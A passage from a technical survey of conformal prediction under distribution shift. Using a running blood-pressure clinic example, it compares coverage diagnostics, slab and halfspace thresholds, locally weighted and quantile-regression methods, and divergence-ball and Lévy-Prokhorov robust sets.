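In the eight-input experiment, L₁-ERT was 0.091 for the failing sets, whose true average deviation is 0.098, and −0.005 for the perfect ones. These values separate the two far more clearly than 0.740 and 0.790 did on the same 1,500 points. A common alternative, which groups the inputs into clusters and averages the deviation over them, gave 0.016 for the failing sets and 0.014 for the perfect ones. It missed the failure because clusters in eight dimensions mix inputs with high and low values of x₁.

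The result depends on the classifier, and a weak one makes coverage look better than it is. On eight real regression datasets, Braun and colleagues compared the L₁-ERT from each classifier with the largest value that any of them found. LightGBM, a method based on decision trees, recovered 69% of that value on average, and clustering recovered 34%. LightGBM took 2.4 seconds per 1,000 points, compared with 11.6 for WSC.

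Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Prediction Assessment*, train a similar classifier but average |h(x) − (1 − α)| directly. They prove that this index converges to the true deviation as the sample grows, but in a finite sample any error in h(x) adds to the index even if coverage is perfect. In ERT, such errors tend to cancel or count against the classifier.

ERT is an average, so it does not replace worst-case coverage. If 1% of patients have 50% coverage, they add only 0.004 to it. However, if its undercoverage part has true value U, coverage in any region of mass δ is at least 1 − α − U/δ, because at worst all the shortfall lies inside that region. In the clinic U = 0.08, so at δ = 0.2 the bound is 0.9 − 0.4 = 0.5, which equals the coverage among patients over 65. But ERT tends to underestimate U, so an analyst can use it to detect a failure but not to certify that a set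 is robust.

### What the noise does to a threshold

Algorithm 1 tunes its threshold to the worst slabs in the calibration sample, so the same noise makes its prediction sets conservative.

To estimate roughly how much the slab search widens the intervals, suppose there are 1,500 calibration points with eight features, δ = 0.1, a 90% target, and errors with the same normal distribution at every x, so that no widening is necessary. Suppose also that the algorithm has to reach the target in all of 1,000 sampled directions (α_v = 0). At the correct threshold, the search would find a slab with about 79% coverage, as it did for the perfect sets. A binomial calculation suggests that the worst observed slab reaches 90% only when overall coverage is about 97%, which makes the intervals about 30% wider than they need to be. The αδ route would make them 57% wider, so in this example the slab search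 avoids only about half of that extra width.

Algorithm 1 does not split the calibration data. It draws its directions independently of the patient data, but uses the same points to choose the ends of each slab and to set the threshold. Setting α_v above zero limits the effect of this reuse, because the algorithm then takes a percentile of the thresholds for the separate directions instead of the largest one. Drawing more directions estimates that percentile more precisely without raising it. The noise within each direction remains, though it matters less when the slabs are large, as in the test with the misspecified model, where each slab held at least 1,667 points.

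Algorithm 2 splits the data, so its choice of direction adds no bias to the observed coverage. It then searches only nested halfspaces along one line, whose observed coverages tend to rise and fall together. If the 1,500 points are divided equally, the smallest halfspaces in the second part hold 75 points, and their observed coverage has a standard error of 3.5 percentage points. In a normal approximation, the lowest observed coverage averages 87%, about 0.76 standard errors below the true coverage. Correcting for this gap widens the intervals by about 8% instead of 30%, even though half of the data was used to find the direction.

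Splitting the data again could remove most of this 8%. The analyst would pick the worst halfspace on one part of the data, then apply split conformal prediction to the patients in that halfspace in another part. The guarantee would then hold only for that halfspace, and if noise had led her to pick the wrong one, coverage in the worst-covered group could stay below the target. Calibrating on all the halfspaces at once protects against this mistake but makes the prediction sets somewhat wider.

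## Balls, named groups and linear classes of reweightings

Algorithms 1 and 2 widen every patient's interval until the worst slab or halfspace has enough coverage. A threshold that varies with x can widen only the intervals where the model's errors are large. For disjoint groups, a separate threshold for each group is enough. Overlapping groups, neighbourhoods of a patient and smooth reweightings need other methods, whose guarantees range from exact to approximate.

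### Balls around a patient

Hore and Barber (2024), in *Conformal prediction with local weights*, illustrate local coverage with patients' ages. No useful method can guarantee 90% coverage among patients who are exactly 25.75 years old, but one might guarantee it on average over any five-year age range. With several features, the equivalent of an age range is a ball, the set of inputs within a distance r of some centre x₀.

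Which patients fall in a ball depends on how the analyst measures distance. Suppose x contains age in years and weight in kilograms, and r = 5. The ball around a patient contains people close to her in both age and weight. If the clinic records weight in grams instead, a ball of the same radius contains hardly anyone, because their weight must be within five grams of hers. The family of all slabs doesn't have this problem, because a change of units turns each slab into another slab but stretches a ball into an ellipsoid. For categorical features, the analyst has to decide what counts as near. In a test on abalones (a kind of shellfish), Hore and Barber treat two animals as neighbours if they have the same sex and differ by at most h in length, diameter, height and weight.

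For a single ball chosen in advance, split conformal prediction on the calibration points inside it is enough. For all balls at once, the method of Barber and colleagues takes the largest quantile over the balls that contain x, which can make every interval infinite. A more obvious approach is to base each patient's threshold on her neighbours, as Guan's localized conformal prediction does using a kernel H, a function of two inputs that is large when they are close. The basic version sets the threshold at x to a quantile of the calibration scores, with each score weighted by how close its input is to x.

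This basic form can lose even marginal coverage. Hore and Barber explain that its threshold suits a random neighbour of the patient, but the patient may differ systematically from her neighbours. For instance, a very old patient's neighbours are mostly younger than she is. Guan's corrected version adjusts the quantile level to restore marginal coverage, but without smoothness assumptions it does not guarantee coverage within neighbourhoods.

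### Moving the centre at random

Hore and Barber's solution, randomly localized conformal prediction, slightly changes the basic form. It draws a random point near the new patient's x, with density H(x, ·), and weights the calibration scores by their closeness to that point.

Suppose the patient is 70 and the kernel treats all ages within three years equally. The method draws a centre between 67 and 73, say 71.5, and uses the calibration patients aged 68.5 to 74.5. If there are 29 of them, the 90% threshold is the 27th smallest of their errors.

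Every patient aged 68.5 to 74.5 was equally likely to produce the centre 71.5. Given that centre, the new patient is an ordinary draw from the patients in this window, so the usual rank argument gives at least 90% coverage. Averaging over the centres gives marginal coverage. With other kernels, conditioning on the centre gives a covariate shift with known weights, and the method of Tibshirani and colleagues is exactly valid for such shifts. Min, Peng and Zou (2026) give a general condition in *A unified theory of conditional coverage in conformal prediction with applications*. When each weight function is scaled to have a population mean of 1, marginal coverage holds if the average weight at every fixed input, over the random choice of function, is also 1. Random centres satisfy this condition, but centring on the patient generally does not.

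The drawback is that two patients with identical records can receive different intervals.

For a kernel that treats all inputs within distance h equally, coverage in a ball of radius r is at least 1 − α minus the share of the ball's population that lies within 2h of its edge. The loss comes from windows that extend beyond the ball. If the inputs are evenly spread over the ball, the share near the edge is

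1 − (1 − 2h/r)^d.

For a five-year age range, r is 2.5 years, and limiting the loss to one percentage point requires an h of about four and a half days. Each window then covers nine days of birth dates. A finite 90% threshold requires at least nine calibration patients in the window, and for a window to hold nine on average, the five-year range must contain about 1,800. With 10 features, h would have to be about r/2,000, and a window would hold about 10⁻³³ of the ball's volume. The guarantee is therefore informative only with few features or a very loose requirement.

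A second guarantee covers smooth reweightings. If the density ratio changes by at most L per unit of distance, coverage falls by at most hL, because the ratio is almost constant within a window. Suppose the clinic's patients are evenly spread between ages 20 and 80, and the density ratio rises linearly from 0.5 to 1.5 over that range. Then L = 1/60 per year, and with h = 3 years coverage falls by at most 5 percentage points, to no less than 85%. Coverage can fall further if the ratio jumps, as the clinic's did at age 65, depending on how many patients are close to the jump.

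The method did better in simulations than these bounds suggest. Hore and Barber used 2,000 calibration points and up to 50 features, and measured coverage inside and outside a ball that held half the population. They chose the kernel widths so that each threshold was based on the equivalent of 50 calibration points. Except with very few features, coverage in each half was about one percentage point from the 90% target, compared with about three for Guan's corrected version. But a ball that holds half the population is much larger than a neighbourhood of one patient, so the result is only weak evidence about coverage for people similar to that patient.

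On data for 4,177 abalones, coverage was about equal for males, females and infants under each of three prediction models, while the corrected version's coverage varied a lot under some of the models. Coverage was about equal because, with this kernel, the random centre always has the same sex as the animal. Each threshold therefore uses only animals of that sex, and the rank argument applies to each sex separately.

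### Quantile regression over a class of reweightings

Gibbs and colleagues let the analyst choose the reweightings directly. She picks d features φ₁(x), …, φ_d(x), and the class ℱ consists of all their weighted sums,

f(x) = β₁φ₁(x) + … + β_dφ_d(x).

For the clinic's two age groups, φ₁ is 1 for younger patients and 0 for older ones, and φ₂ is the reverse. The non-negative functions in ℱ are then, up to scale, the density ratios that change the shares of the two groups.

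The threshold g(x) also comes from ℱ. Quantile regression picks the g with the smallest total pinball loss, which adds 1 − α for each unit by which a score exceeds g(x) and α for each unit by which it falls short. Suppose α = 0.1 and g must be constant. Raising g by a small amount δ lowers the loss by 0.9δ for each score above it and increases the loss by 0.1δ for each score below it, so the loss is smallest when 90% of the scores are below g. In a larger class, one can also raise g by a small multiple of any f in ℱ, which moves the threshold more where f(x) is large. At the minimum, no such change lowers the loss, so this single regression puts about 90% of the scores, weighted by f, below g for every f in ℱ.

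A threshold fitted to the calibration data alone tends to be too low for new patients. Gibbs and colleagues therefore add the new patient to the regression, with a guess S for her unknown score. The prediction set contains every outcome y for which the threshold at x, fitted with S = s(x, y), is at least S. When S is the true score, the regression treats all n + 1 patients alike. By exchangeability, the new patient's weighted chance of being covered equals the weighted average over all of them, which is at least 1 − α. By their Theorem 2, coverage is at least 1 − α under every shift whose density ratio is proportional to a non-negative f in ℱ, at any sample size and for any distribution of the data. If ℱ contains only constants, the method is split conformal prediction.

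The analyst can find the cut-off by repeatedly halving an interval, because outcomes pass from inside the set to outside only once as S rises. For a finite-dimensional class, she can find it faster by fitting one regression to the calibration data and updating it for each new patient. The running time depends much more on d than on n.

Groups may overlap. If ℱ contains a constant and indicators for patients over 65 and for women, the threshold is a base value plus one adjustment for age and one for sex. Coverage is at least 90% among patients over 65 and among women, but it may be lower among women over 65 because ℱ has no indicator for them. Adding that indicator as a fourth feature would extend the guarantee to this group.

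### Exact coverage and overcoverage

A function with d coefficients can pass exactly through d scores. If the scores have a continuous distribution, at most d of the n + 1 patients lie exactly on the fitted threshold, and the unrandomized version counts them all as covered. By exchangeability, the new patient is one of them with probability at most d/(n + 1). At worst, all such cases fall in the same group G. For a collection 𝒢 of groups, coverage in G is therefore at most

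1 − α + |𝒢| / ((n + 1) · P(X ∈ G)),

where |𝒢| is the number of groups.

With the clinic's 99 calibration patients, the upper bound on coverage for patients over 65 is 90% plus 2/(100 × 0.2), or 100%, which is uninformative. Separate split conformal thresholds overcover by at most 1/21, or 4.8 percentage points, with 20 older calibration patients. The general bound is looser because it allows for both patients on the fitted threshold being older, whereas disjoint groups have one such patient each. With 1,000 calibration patients, the general bound's excess over 90% falls to one percentage point.

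The randomized version has coverage of exactly 1 − α for every non-negative f in ℱ. The regression's dual solution gives the new patient a value of −α if her score is below the fit, 1 − α if it is above, and something in between if it is on the fit. The method draws a uniform random number between −α and 1 − α and includes the outcomes whose dual value is below that number. As with random centres, identical patients may receive different intervals.

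### Slabs and halfspaces as linear classes

Gibbs and colleagues illustrate the group guarantee with one input and all intervals whose endpoints lie on the grid 0, 0.5, 1, …, 5. These 55 intervals are all unions of ten half-unit intervals, so the class has only 10 dimensions. In effect, the method sets a separate threshold in each half-unit interval. In their simulation, split conformal prediction intervals had constant width and only marginal coverage, while the new prediction intervals adapted to the noise and reached the target coverage in the subgroups.

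The same construction works for slabs along any direction v. The analyst divides the values of v·x into m bins and includes an indicator for each. A slab whose ends fall inside bins is not in the class, but its miscoverage is still bounded. If there are 50 bins with 2% of the population each, a slab with 20% of the population fits inside a slab that ends at bin edges and has at most 24%. Misses in the larger slab make up at most 0.1 × 0.24 = 2.4% of the population, so miscoverage in the original slab is at most 12%.

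Slabs and halfspaces with the same cut-points produce the same linear class of reweightings, because the indicator of a slab is the difference of two halfspace indicators. If coverage is exactly 90% in two nested halfspaces, it is also exactly 90% in the slab between them. Single thresholds guarantee only that coverage is at least 90%, so the two families can differ in that case.

Each further direction adds m − 1 dimensions, so ten features with ten bins each give 91. For a slab with 20% of the population, the bound on overcoverage is 9 percentage points with 5,000 calibration points and 0.9 with 50,000. Using ten bins for each of the 5,000 directions that Algorithm 1 samples would give 45,001 dimensions. Once d reaches n + 1, the regression can fit every score exactly, including any guess S, and the unrandomized set contains every outcome. This method can therefore protect along a few well-chosen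 directions but not along all of them.

The option with the fewest dimensions uses one cut-point per feature. In another simulation, Gibbs and colleagues use a constant and the indicators of the halfspaces x_i > 0. This class has d + 1 dimensions for d features, and its coverage guarantee also applies to the opposite halfspaces, x_i ≤ 0. Over 100 calibration samples per setting, marginal coverage averaged 90%, the target, for the randomized version and was somewhat higher for the unrandomized one.

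Adding features that have nothing to do with the errors still makes the intervals worse. When the researchers generated outcomes unrelated to any input, enlarging the class lengthened the intervals and increased the worst coverage error, purely because of overfitting.

### Robust sets that are narrower than plain ones

In the three-band example with noise of 1, 2 and 1, a single threshold had to rise from 2.28 for plain split conformal prediction to 2.62 for halfspaces and 3.29 for slabs. If ℱ contains an indicator for each band, the thresholds with unlimited data are 1.645, 3.290 and 1.645. Their average, 2.19, is below the plain threshold.

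These sets are also robust to any covariate shift, because the noise depends only on the band and coverage is therefore 90% at every x. So how conservative a set is depends on its form as well as on the family of shifts. Varying the threshold doesn't always make sets narrower than plain ones, as the clinic's two age groups showed. It also takes more data. With 1,000 calibration points, the bound on overcoverage in each band is 0.9 percentage points.

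### Kernel classes

An analyst who cannot name the relevant groups may want a class rich enough to approximate any smooth reweighting, but exact coverage over such a class requires trivial prediction sets. Gibbs and colleagues use a reproducing kernel Hilbert space, whose functions are built from sums of bumps K(x, ·) centred at different inputs. Their threshold adds a function g_K from this space to an ordinary linear part, and the regression includes a penalty λ‖g_K‖² to keep g_K from fitting every score.

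The penalty shifts coverage away from the target by an amount that one can calculate. For a non-negative reweighting f with kernel part f_K, coverage is approximately

1 − α − 2λ · ⟨g_K, f_K⟩ / E[f(X)],

where the angle brackets denote the inner product of the space. Reweightings with f_K = 0 keep almost exactly 1 − α. For the others, the analyst can estimate the expected coverage from the fitted regression, with an error of order √(d log n/n) under regularity conditions.

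The formula is simplest for a shift towards inputs near a single x, with f = K(x, ·). The inner product is then g_K(x), the amount that the flexible part adds to the threshold at x. If this is positive, the penalty has kept the regression from raising the threshold further, so coverage near x is too low. For example, with λ = 1, g_K(x) = 0.02 and an average weight of 0.5, the expected coverage is 90% − 8% = 82%. The formula doesn't guarantee 90% coverage, but the analyst can use it to find where coverage is low before any new patients arrive.

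A variant penalises the steepness of the threshold function. Under a density ratio with slope at most L, coverage is at least 1 − α − λL. This bound has the same form as the one for random centres, with λ in place of the window size h. Gibbs and colleagues prefer kernels in practice because this variant can overcover badly when there are more than a few features.

Local weights and kernel classes involve similar trade-offs. Min and colleagues divide conditional miscoverage into three errors, which come from estimating the score, from the finite calibration sample, and from the mismatch between the distribution used for calibration and the one at the input of interest. With local weights, a smaller window reduces the mismatch but leaves fewer calibration points. With kernel classes, a lower λ lets the threshold adapt more closely to each neighbourhood but also fits more noise.

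### Crime rates and cell images

Gibbs and colleagues tested the kernel version on data about violent crime in US communities. The features included population size, unemployment, median income, and the age and racial make-up of each community. In each of 200 random splits, they used 650 communities for fitting, 650 for calibration and 694 for testing, with a 90% coverage target. The linear part contained a constant and the percentages of Black, White, Hispanic and Asian residents. Weighting by the Hispanic percentage, for example, counts a community with 40% Hispanic residents four times as much as one with 10%.

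Coverage reached the target overall and under all four weightings, while split conformal prediction reached it only overall. Coverage also improved among the communities in the top 50%, 30% and 10% for each racial group, although the class contained no indicators for these subgroups.

The kernel formula predicted low coverage in communities with many older residents and high coverage in those with high incomes. For the two communities the researchers examined closely, it matched the coverage observed in their neighbourhoods. But these neighbourhoods were large, with weights equivalent to about 275 of the 694 test communities, so the match is weaker evidence for small ones. The researchers chose λ by cross-validation, which the theory does not cover, but this choice did no visible harm.

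They also compared set widths, using all linear functions of the features as the class. Most methods produced sets of similar size. The exception was split conformal prediction around an ordinary linear regression, which produced relatively wide sets. With the same regression model, varying the threshold gave narrower sets and better coverage under the reweightings, much as in the three-band example.

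A second experiment used RxRx1, a collection of microscope images from 51 laboratory experiments on four types of cell. The task is to identify which of 1,339 genetic treatments the cells received. Image quality varies between experiments, but a new image may not be labelled with its experiment, in which case the analyst cannot look up a threshold for its group. The researchers took a neural network trained on 37 experiments and divided the images from the other 14 into training and test sets. They fitted a classifier on half of the training images to predict which experiment an image comes from, used its predicted probabilities as the features φ, and calibrated on the other half.

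Coverage was close to 90% across experiments and cell types, whereas the coverage of split conformal prediction varied widely. The test images came from the same 14 experiments as the calibration images, so the result shows protection against a new mixture of known experiments, but a new experiment could still fall outside the class.

### Coverage for one calibration sample

The exact guarantees average over calibration samples, but an analyst has only one. Jung and colleagues, whose work Gibbs and colleagues build on, fit a quantile regression on group indicators without including the new patient in the data. The threshold function is fixed once calibration is complete, and they bound its coverage error in each group given the calibration sample. Their bound needs smoothness assumptions and shrinks only with the fourth root of the sample size.

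Duchi, in *Sample-Conditional Coverage in Conformal Prediction*, removes these assumptions and improves the rate. For d groups and any t ≥ 0, with probability at least 1 − 3 log₂(n) · e^(−t) over the calibration sample, miscoverage in every group G is at most

α + c · [√(α(d log n + t)/(n · P(X ∈ G))) + (d log n + t)/(n · P(X ∈ G))],

where c is an unspecified constant. Apart from logarithms, halving the error now takes about four times as much data instead of sixteen. The rate matches the lower bound of Areces and colleagues up to logarithmic factors, so no other method that sets a threshold as a function of x can have a much better one in the worst case.

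As with the theorem behind Algorithm 1, the rate is more useful than the numbers. With 5,000 points, 10 groups, α = 0.1 and a group that holds 20% of the population, the added error is 0.19 at 95% probability if c = 1. For comparison, the observed coverage of a fixed set in such a group has a standard deviation of about 0.01.

Duchi notes that methods that refit the regression for each new patient cannot have such a guarantee without further assumptions. In simulations by Gibbs and colleagues, however, the coverage of their refitting method stayed close to the target across calibration samples, while plain quantile regression fell noticeably short with only 10 or 20 calibration points per feature.

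Duchi explains the size of the shortfall with a result by Bai and colleagues that, for normally distributed inputs, marginal coverage is too low by about (d/n)(½ − α). With α = 0.1 and ten calibration points per feature, this is four percentage points. Fitting the regression at a higher level, here 94.4%, can compensate. This correction worked well in a simulation with the halfspaces x_i > 0. A cruder one, which multiplies the target by 1 + d/n to get 99%, was somewhat conservative. Both are heuristics, and they fail when data are scarce. With five calibration points per feature, even the milder correction requires a level of 100%.

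### Groups missing from the inputs

In the RxRx1 experiment, a classifier could infer the group from the image. In *Shape-Adaptive Conditional Calibration for Conformal Prediction via Minimax Optimization*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) allow the groups to depend on a variable Z, such as a protected attribute, that is available for the calibration data but not for new patients. They choose the prediction set, as a function of x, to minimise the largest penalised coverage error over a class of weights f(Z).

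It can also change the shape of the set. A natural prediction set for a patient's systolic and diastolic blood pressure is an ellipse. If a fixed score determines its shape, the method of Gibbs and colleagues can enlarge or shrink the ellipse but not rotate it, even if the two pressures are more closely related in some patients than in others. Bao and colleagues fit the shape during calibration and report smaller sets in their experiments.

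Their guarantee concerns an average. If the class of weights is rich enough, the method minimises the mean squared difference between miscoverage and α across the values of Z, which can leave a small group with low coverage. Suppose the clinic's x contains no information about age, so every patient receives the same half-width. If 20% of patients are over 65, minimising the squared error gives 18 mmHg, the half-width needed for 90% coverage among them. If only 3% are over 65, the minimum is at about 9.1 mmHg, which gives them 45% coverage. Their large shortfall counts for less than the overcoverage that 18 mmHg would cause among everyone else. Yang and Jin's method gives 18 mmHg in both cases, because it applies the largest group threshold to everyone when the groups share one score.

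## Divergence balls and how their radius is set

The families described so far specify which inputs might become more common. A divergence ball limits how much the distribution may change overall, but allows changes in any direction, including changes in the distribution of Y given X. It can therefore cover a case like the clinic's new drug, which x does not record, if the drug's effect is small enough.

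### Measuring the size of a shift

Let P be the original joint distribution of inputs and outcomes and Q the new one. The density ratio w = dQ/dP now depends on y as well as x. An f-divergence averages a convex function f of this ratio over the original population:

D_f(Q‖P) = E_P[f(w(X, Y))], where f(1) = 0.

By Jensen's inequality, D_f(Q‖P) is never negative, and it is zero when Q = P. Choosing f(t) = t log t gives the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, and f(t) = (t − 1)² gives the chi-square divergence, which is the variance under P of the likelihood ratio w = dQ/dP. The ball of radius ρ contains every Q with D_f(Q‖P) ≤ ρ.

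When the clinic's share of older patients rises from 20% to 50%, the density ratio is 0.625 for younger patients and 2.5 for older patients, so the chi-square divergence is 0.8 × 0.375² + 0.2 × 1.5² ≈ 0.56.

Cauchois and colleagues place the ball around the distribution of the nonconformity scores because the coverage of a single threshold depends only on that distribution. This is safe because the scores never shift by more than the data do. The density ratio at a given score is the average of w over all cases with that score, and averaging cannot raise the mean of a convex function. This result is called the data processing inequality. In the clinic, errors below 10 mmHg become 0.83 times as common and larger errors 2.5 times as common, so the divergence between the score distributions is only 0.25.

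The difference can be much larger. In the simulation with a misspecified model, Cauchois and colleagues moved the mean of one input by two standard deviations, which is a chi-square divergence of e⁴ − 1, or about 54. But if the model is correct, the distribution of the scores does not change, so their divergence is zero.

### An ordinary quantile at a higher level

Proposition 1 of Cauchois and colleagues reduces the worst case over the whole ball to a problem with one unknown. Take any threshold, and let β be its coverage in the original population. To reduce coverage to z, a new distribution has to give the covered cases an average density ratio of z/β and the missed cases an average of (1 − z)/(1 − β). By Jensen's inequality, the cheapest way to do this is to use the same ratio for all covered cases and the same ratio for all missed ones. Coverage z is therefore possible within the ball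 exactly when

β · f(z/β) + (1 − β) · f((1 − z)/(1 − β)) ≤ ρ.

Let g_ρ(β) be the smallest z that satisfies this. It is the worst-case coverage of the threshold, and it rises with β. For coverage of at least 1 − α throughout the ball, the analyst needs the smallest threshold with g_ρ(β) ≥ 1 − α, which is the quantile of the original scores at level g_ρ⁻¹(1 − α) instead of 1 − α. This level depends only on f, ρ and α, so it is the same for every model and dataset, and a computer can find it by bisection.

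For the chi-square divergence, the left-hand side simplifies to (β − z)²/(β(1 − β)), which gives

g_ρ(β) = β − √(ρβ(1 − β)),

or zero if this is negative. Coverage can thus fall by at most √ρ times √(β(1 − β)), the standard deviation of a variable that is 1 for covered cases and 0 for missed ones. Setting g_ρ(β) = τ, with τ = 1 − α, and solving for β gives the required level:

β = [τ + ρ/2 + √(ρ²/4 + ρτ(1 − τ))] / (1 + ρ).

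Cauchois and colleagues print the formula with 2ρ under the root instead of ρ. They state it for f(t) = (t − 1)², but it belongs to f(t) = ½(t − 1)², which they use when they first define the chi-square divergence. With a 95% target and ρ = 0.01, the radius they fix in their tests on nine regression datasets, the printed formula gives a level of 0.973, while the correct level for (t − 1)² is 0.968. If the errors are normally distributed, the printed formula makes the intervals 13% wider than at the 95% level, and the correct one makes them 9% wider. Anyone who reports a radius should therefore also state f. From here on, the chi-square divergence uses (t − 1)².

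### Coverage when the shift is larger than expected

Theorem 1 of Cauchois and colleagues covers finite samples and also allows for a wrong guess about the radius. Let ρ* be the true divergence between the new scores and the old ones, and suppose the n calibration scores are independent draws. Coverage is then at least

g_ρ*(⌈n · g_ρ⁻¹(1 − α)⌉ / (n + 1)).

If ρ* is at most ρ, coverage is at least 1 − α minus a constant divided by n + 1. The constant is about 1.2 for ρ = 0.01 and a 95% target, so with 1,000 calibration points the shortfall is at most 0.12 percentage points. Multiplying the level by 1 + 1/n removes the shortfall. With 99 calibration patients, the corrected method uses the 97th smallest error as the threshold, while split conformal prediction uses the 95th. The corrected method needs at least 30 patients for a finite threshold, compared with 19 for split conformal prediction.

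If ρ* exceeds ρ, the guarantee weakens gradually. The table shows the lowest possible coverage with unlimited calibration data.

| True divergence ρ* | Split conformal, 95% target | Robust set with ρ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95.0% | 96.8% |
| 0.01 | 92.8% | 95.0% |
| 0.04 | 90.6% | 93.2% |
| 0.25 | 84.1% | 87.9% |
| 1 | 73.2% | 79.1% |

Because of the square root, even a tiny radius has a noticeable effect, while a shift 25 times as large as planned lowers the robust set's coverage by about seven points. These figures are worst cases for a given size of shift. A shift that makes missed cases rarer raises coverage, however large its divergence.

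### From a slab threshold to a radius

A radius of 0.01 means little to a doctor, who could more easily say which patients might become more common. Cauchois and colleagues therefore derive ρ from slabs or halfspaces. Algorithm 1 or 2 finds the threshold that gives enough coverage in the regions, and the analyst then looks for the radius that leads to the same threshold. If it is the j-th smallest of n scores, its observed coverage is β = j/n, and the chi-square radius is

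ρ = (β − (1 − α))² / (β(1 − β)).

Their Lemma 3.1 shows that the prediction sets are the same whether the analyst uses the threshold or the radius, provided all the scores are distinct. If the threshold is the largest calibration score, the radius is infinite, but only because reweighting the sample can't produce a score larger than those already in it.

In the three-band example with a noisy middle band and a 90% target, the slab threshold of 3.290 covers 96.6% of outcomes overall, which corresponds to a radius of 0.133. The halfspace threshold of 2.615 covers 93.0%, which corresponds to a radius of 0.014.

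A slab threshold with a positive radius also protects against shifts that are not covariate shifts. Coverage stays at 90% or more as long as the missed cases become no more than 2.9 times as common, whether because the noisy band grows or because a new drug changes the outcomes. But any set with 96.6% marginal coverage has this protection. The slab search only chooses the 96.6% level, based on how uneven the errors are across today's inputs. If the noise is the same in all three bands, the slab threshold equals the ordinary one, the radius is zero, and the set has no margin against a new drug. Uneven errors today are at best indirect evidence about how outcomes will change later. Cauchois and colleagues describe their method of choosing the radius as heuristic and call the right level of robustness perhaps the most glaring open question.

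The ball also need not contain the slabs that determined its size. Restricting the population to the noisy band gives a divergence of 2 in the inputs and about 0.36 in the scores, both well above the ball's radius of 0.133. Coverage in that band is still 90%, because the restriction makes many covered cases more common along with the missed ones, so it is far from the most harmful shift of its size.

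### A ball that contains every third of the population

An analyst might instead choose the radius so that the ball contains every restriction to a region of mass δ or more. Such a restriction to a region of mass exactly δ has density ratio 1/δ inside the region and 0 outside, so its chi-square divergence is

δ(1/δ − 1)² + (1 − δ) = 1/δ − 1.

For δ = 1/3 the radius is 2, and the formula gives a level of 0.9988 for a 95% target. The αδ approach protects the same regions with a level of only 1 − 0.05/3 = 0.9833. The KL divergence of the same restriction is log 3 ≈ 1.10, and a KL ball of that radius requires a much higher level than either. The last column of the table gives the half-width of the interval for standard normal errors, compared with 1.96 for the non-robust 95% interval.

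| Limit on the density ratio | Share of original cases the set may miss | Half-width |
|---|---|---|
| At most 3 everywhere (αδ route) | 1.67% | 2.39 |
| Chi-square divergence at most 2 | 0.12% | 3.24 |
| KL divergence at most log 3 | about 5 in a trillion | 6.9 |

All three families contain the restrictions to a third of the population, but the chi-square and KL balls also contain much more extreme distributions. With the αδ route, the density ratio is at most 3, so miscoverage at most triples. The chi-square ball limits only the average squared difference between the density ratio and 1. If misses are rare, the ratio on them can be very large and still add little to this average. When 0.12% of cases are misses, making them 42 times as common raises miscoverage to about 5% and uses up the radius of 2, since 0.0012 × 41² is about 2. The KL divergence penalises large ratios even less, because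 t log t grows more slowly than t².

The αδ route is also a divergence ball, with f equal to 0 up to t = 3 and infinite above that. Proposition 1 gives the level 0.9833 for this f. So the shape of f can matter more than the radius, and the usual choices of f work better for shifts that are small for everyone than for shifts that make one group several times as common. A finite threshold requires at least 838 calibration points with the chi-square ball, compared with 59 for the αδ route.

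### Inputs that have never occurred

Slabs, halfspaces, named groups, linear classes and divergence balls all reweight the original population. If the clinic has never treated anyone over 85, none of these families contains a population with such patients, whatever the values of δ or ρ. Cauchois and colleagues require f(t)/t to grow without limit, which makes the divergence infinite whenever the new distribution puts any mass where the old one had none. Many ordinary changes do this. For example, a new scanner may produce images that all differ slightly from any earlier image.

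Aolaritei, Jordan and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Prediction under Lévy-Prokhorov Distribution Shifts*, allow for such changes with a ball that has two parameters, a distance ε and a share κ. The ball contains every distribution that can be produced by moving each case by at most ε and then replacing a share of at most κ of the cases with anything. It reduces to a Wasserstein ball of infinite order (W∞) when κ = 0, and when ε = 0 it limits the total variation distance, which is the largest change in the probability of any event, to κ.

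The scores of the moved cases change little if the score function is smooth. Suppose that moving a case by a distance ε changes its score by at most kε, where k is a Lipschitz constant of the score. In the worst case, all scores rise by kε, and the replacements turn a share κ of covered cases into misses. The threshold for coverage of at least 1 − α is therefore

(quantile of the original scores at level 1 − α + κ) + kε.

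Suppose the clinic's errors may each grow by up to 1 mmHg and 2% of its cases may change arbitrarily. The 92% quantile of the original errors is 12 mmHg, so the threshold rises from 10 to 13 mmHg. With n calibration points, the method loses less than 1/(n + 1) of coverage, and using a slightly higher level removes this loss.

The guarantee holds for inputs that have never occurred, but only if they and their outcomes lie close to cases that have occurred. If patients over 85 respond to treatment quite differently from 80-year-olds, they count towards κ. How close two cases are also depends on the units of the features, as it does for balls around a patient.

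If κ, the allowance for replaced cases, exceeds α, those cases alone can push coverage below the target, and no finite threshold is enough. Restricting the population to a third of its members replaces two thirds of it, so this kind of ball can't include such a shift through κ at any useful target.

We can compare the balls by using the clinic's change in age mix again and giving each ball the smallest radius that contains the resulting shift in the scores. Under the shift itself, 90% coverage requires a threshold of 16 mmHg.

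| What the ball limits | Smallest radius | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Largest density ratio | 2.5 | 16.0 mmHg |
| Chi-square divergence | 0.25 | 17.6 mmHg |
| KL divergence | 0.092 | 18.2 mmHg |
| Total variation | 0.15 | none |
| W∞ distance | 6 mmHg | 16.0 mmHg |

The W∞ distance between two score distributions is the largest difference between their quantiles at the same level, a fact that *A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Long, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses in its proofs. In the clinic, the difference happens to be largest at the 90% level, where the quantile rises from 10 to 16 mmHg, so adding the distance of 6 mmHg to the threshold gives exactly the correction needed. At other target levels, adding 6 mmHg would raise the threshold too much.

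An analyst who knew only that the inputs' chi-square divergence was 0.56 would have to use 0.56 as the radius, which would give a threshold of 18.7 mmHg. This is more than the 18 mmHg that gives every patient at least 90% coverage.

### Results with noisy and relocated cameras

Aolaritei and colleagues tested their method on handwritten digits (MNIST) and ImageNet photographs. They added random noise to every pixel, corrupted between 1% and 5% of the test labels, and aimed for 90% coverage. Split conformal prediction lost more coverage as the perturbations grew, while their method and the chi-square method both maintained it. The two methods' sets were about the same size on ImageNet, but the chi-square sets were significantly larger on MNIST.

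The comparison is somewhat uneven. The researchers tuned the chi-square method's radius separately for each noise level and found that coverage was very sensitive to it. For their own method, they set κ to the share of corrupted labels, which they knew because they had corrupted the labels themselves. They also used k = 2 throughout, because the Lipschitz constant estimated from data gave a rather loose bound. This worked in every test, but the coverage is an empirical finding, since the guarantee does not apply to a k below the true constant.

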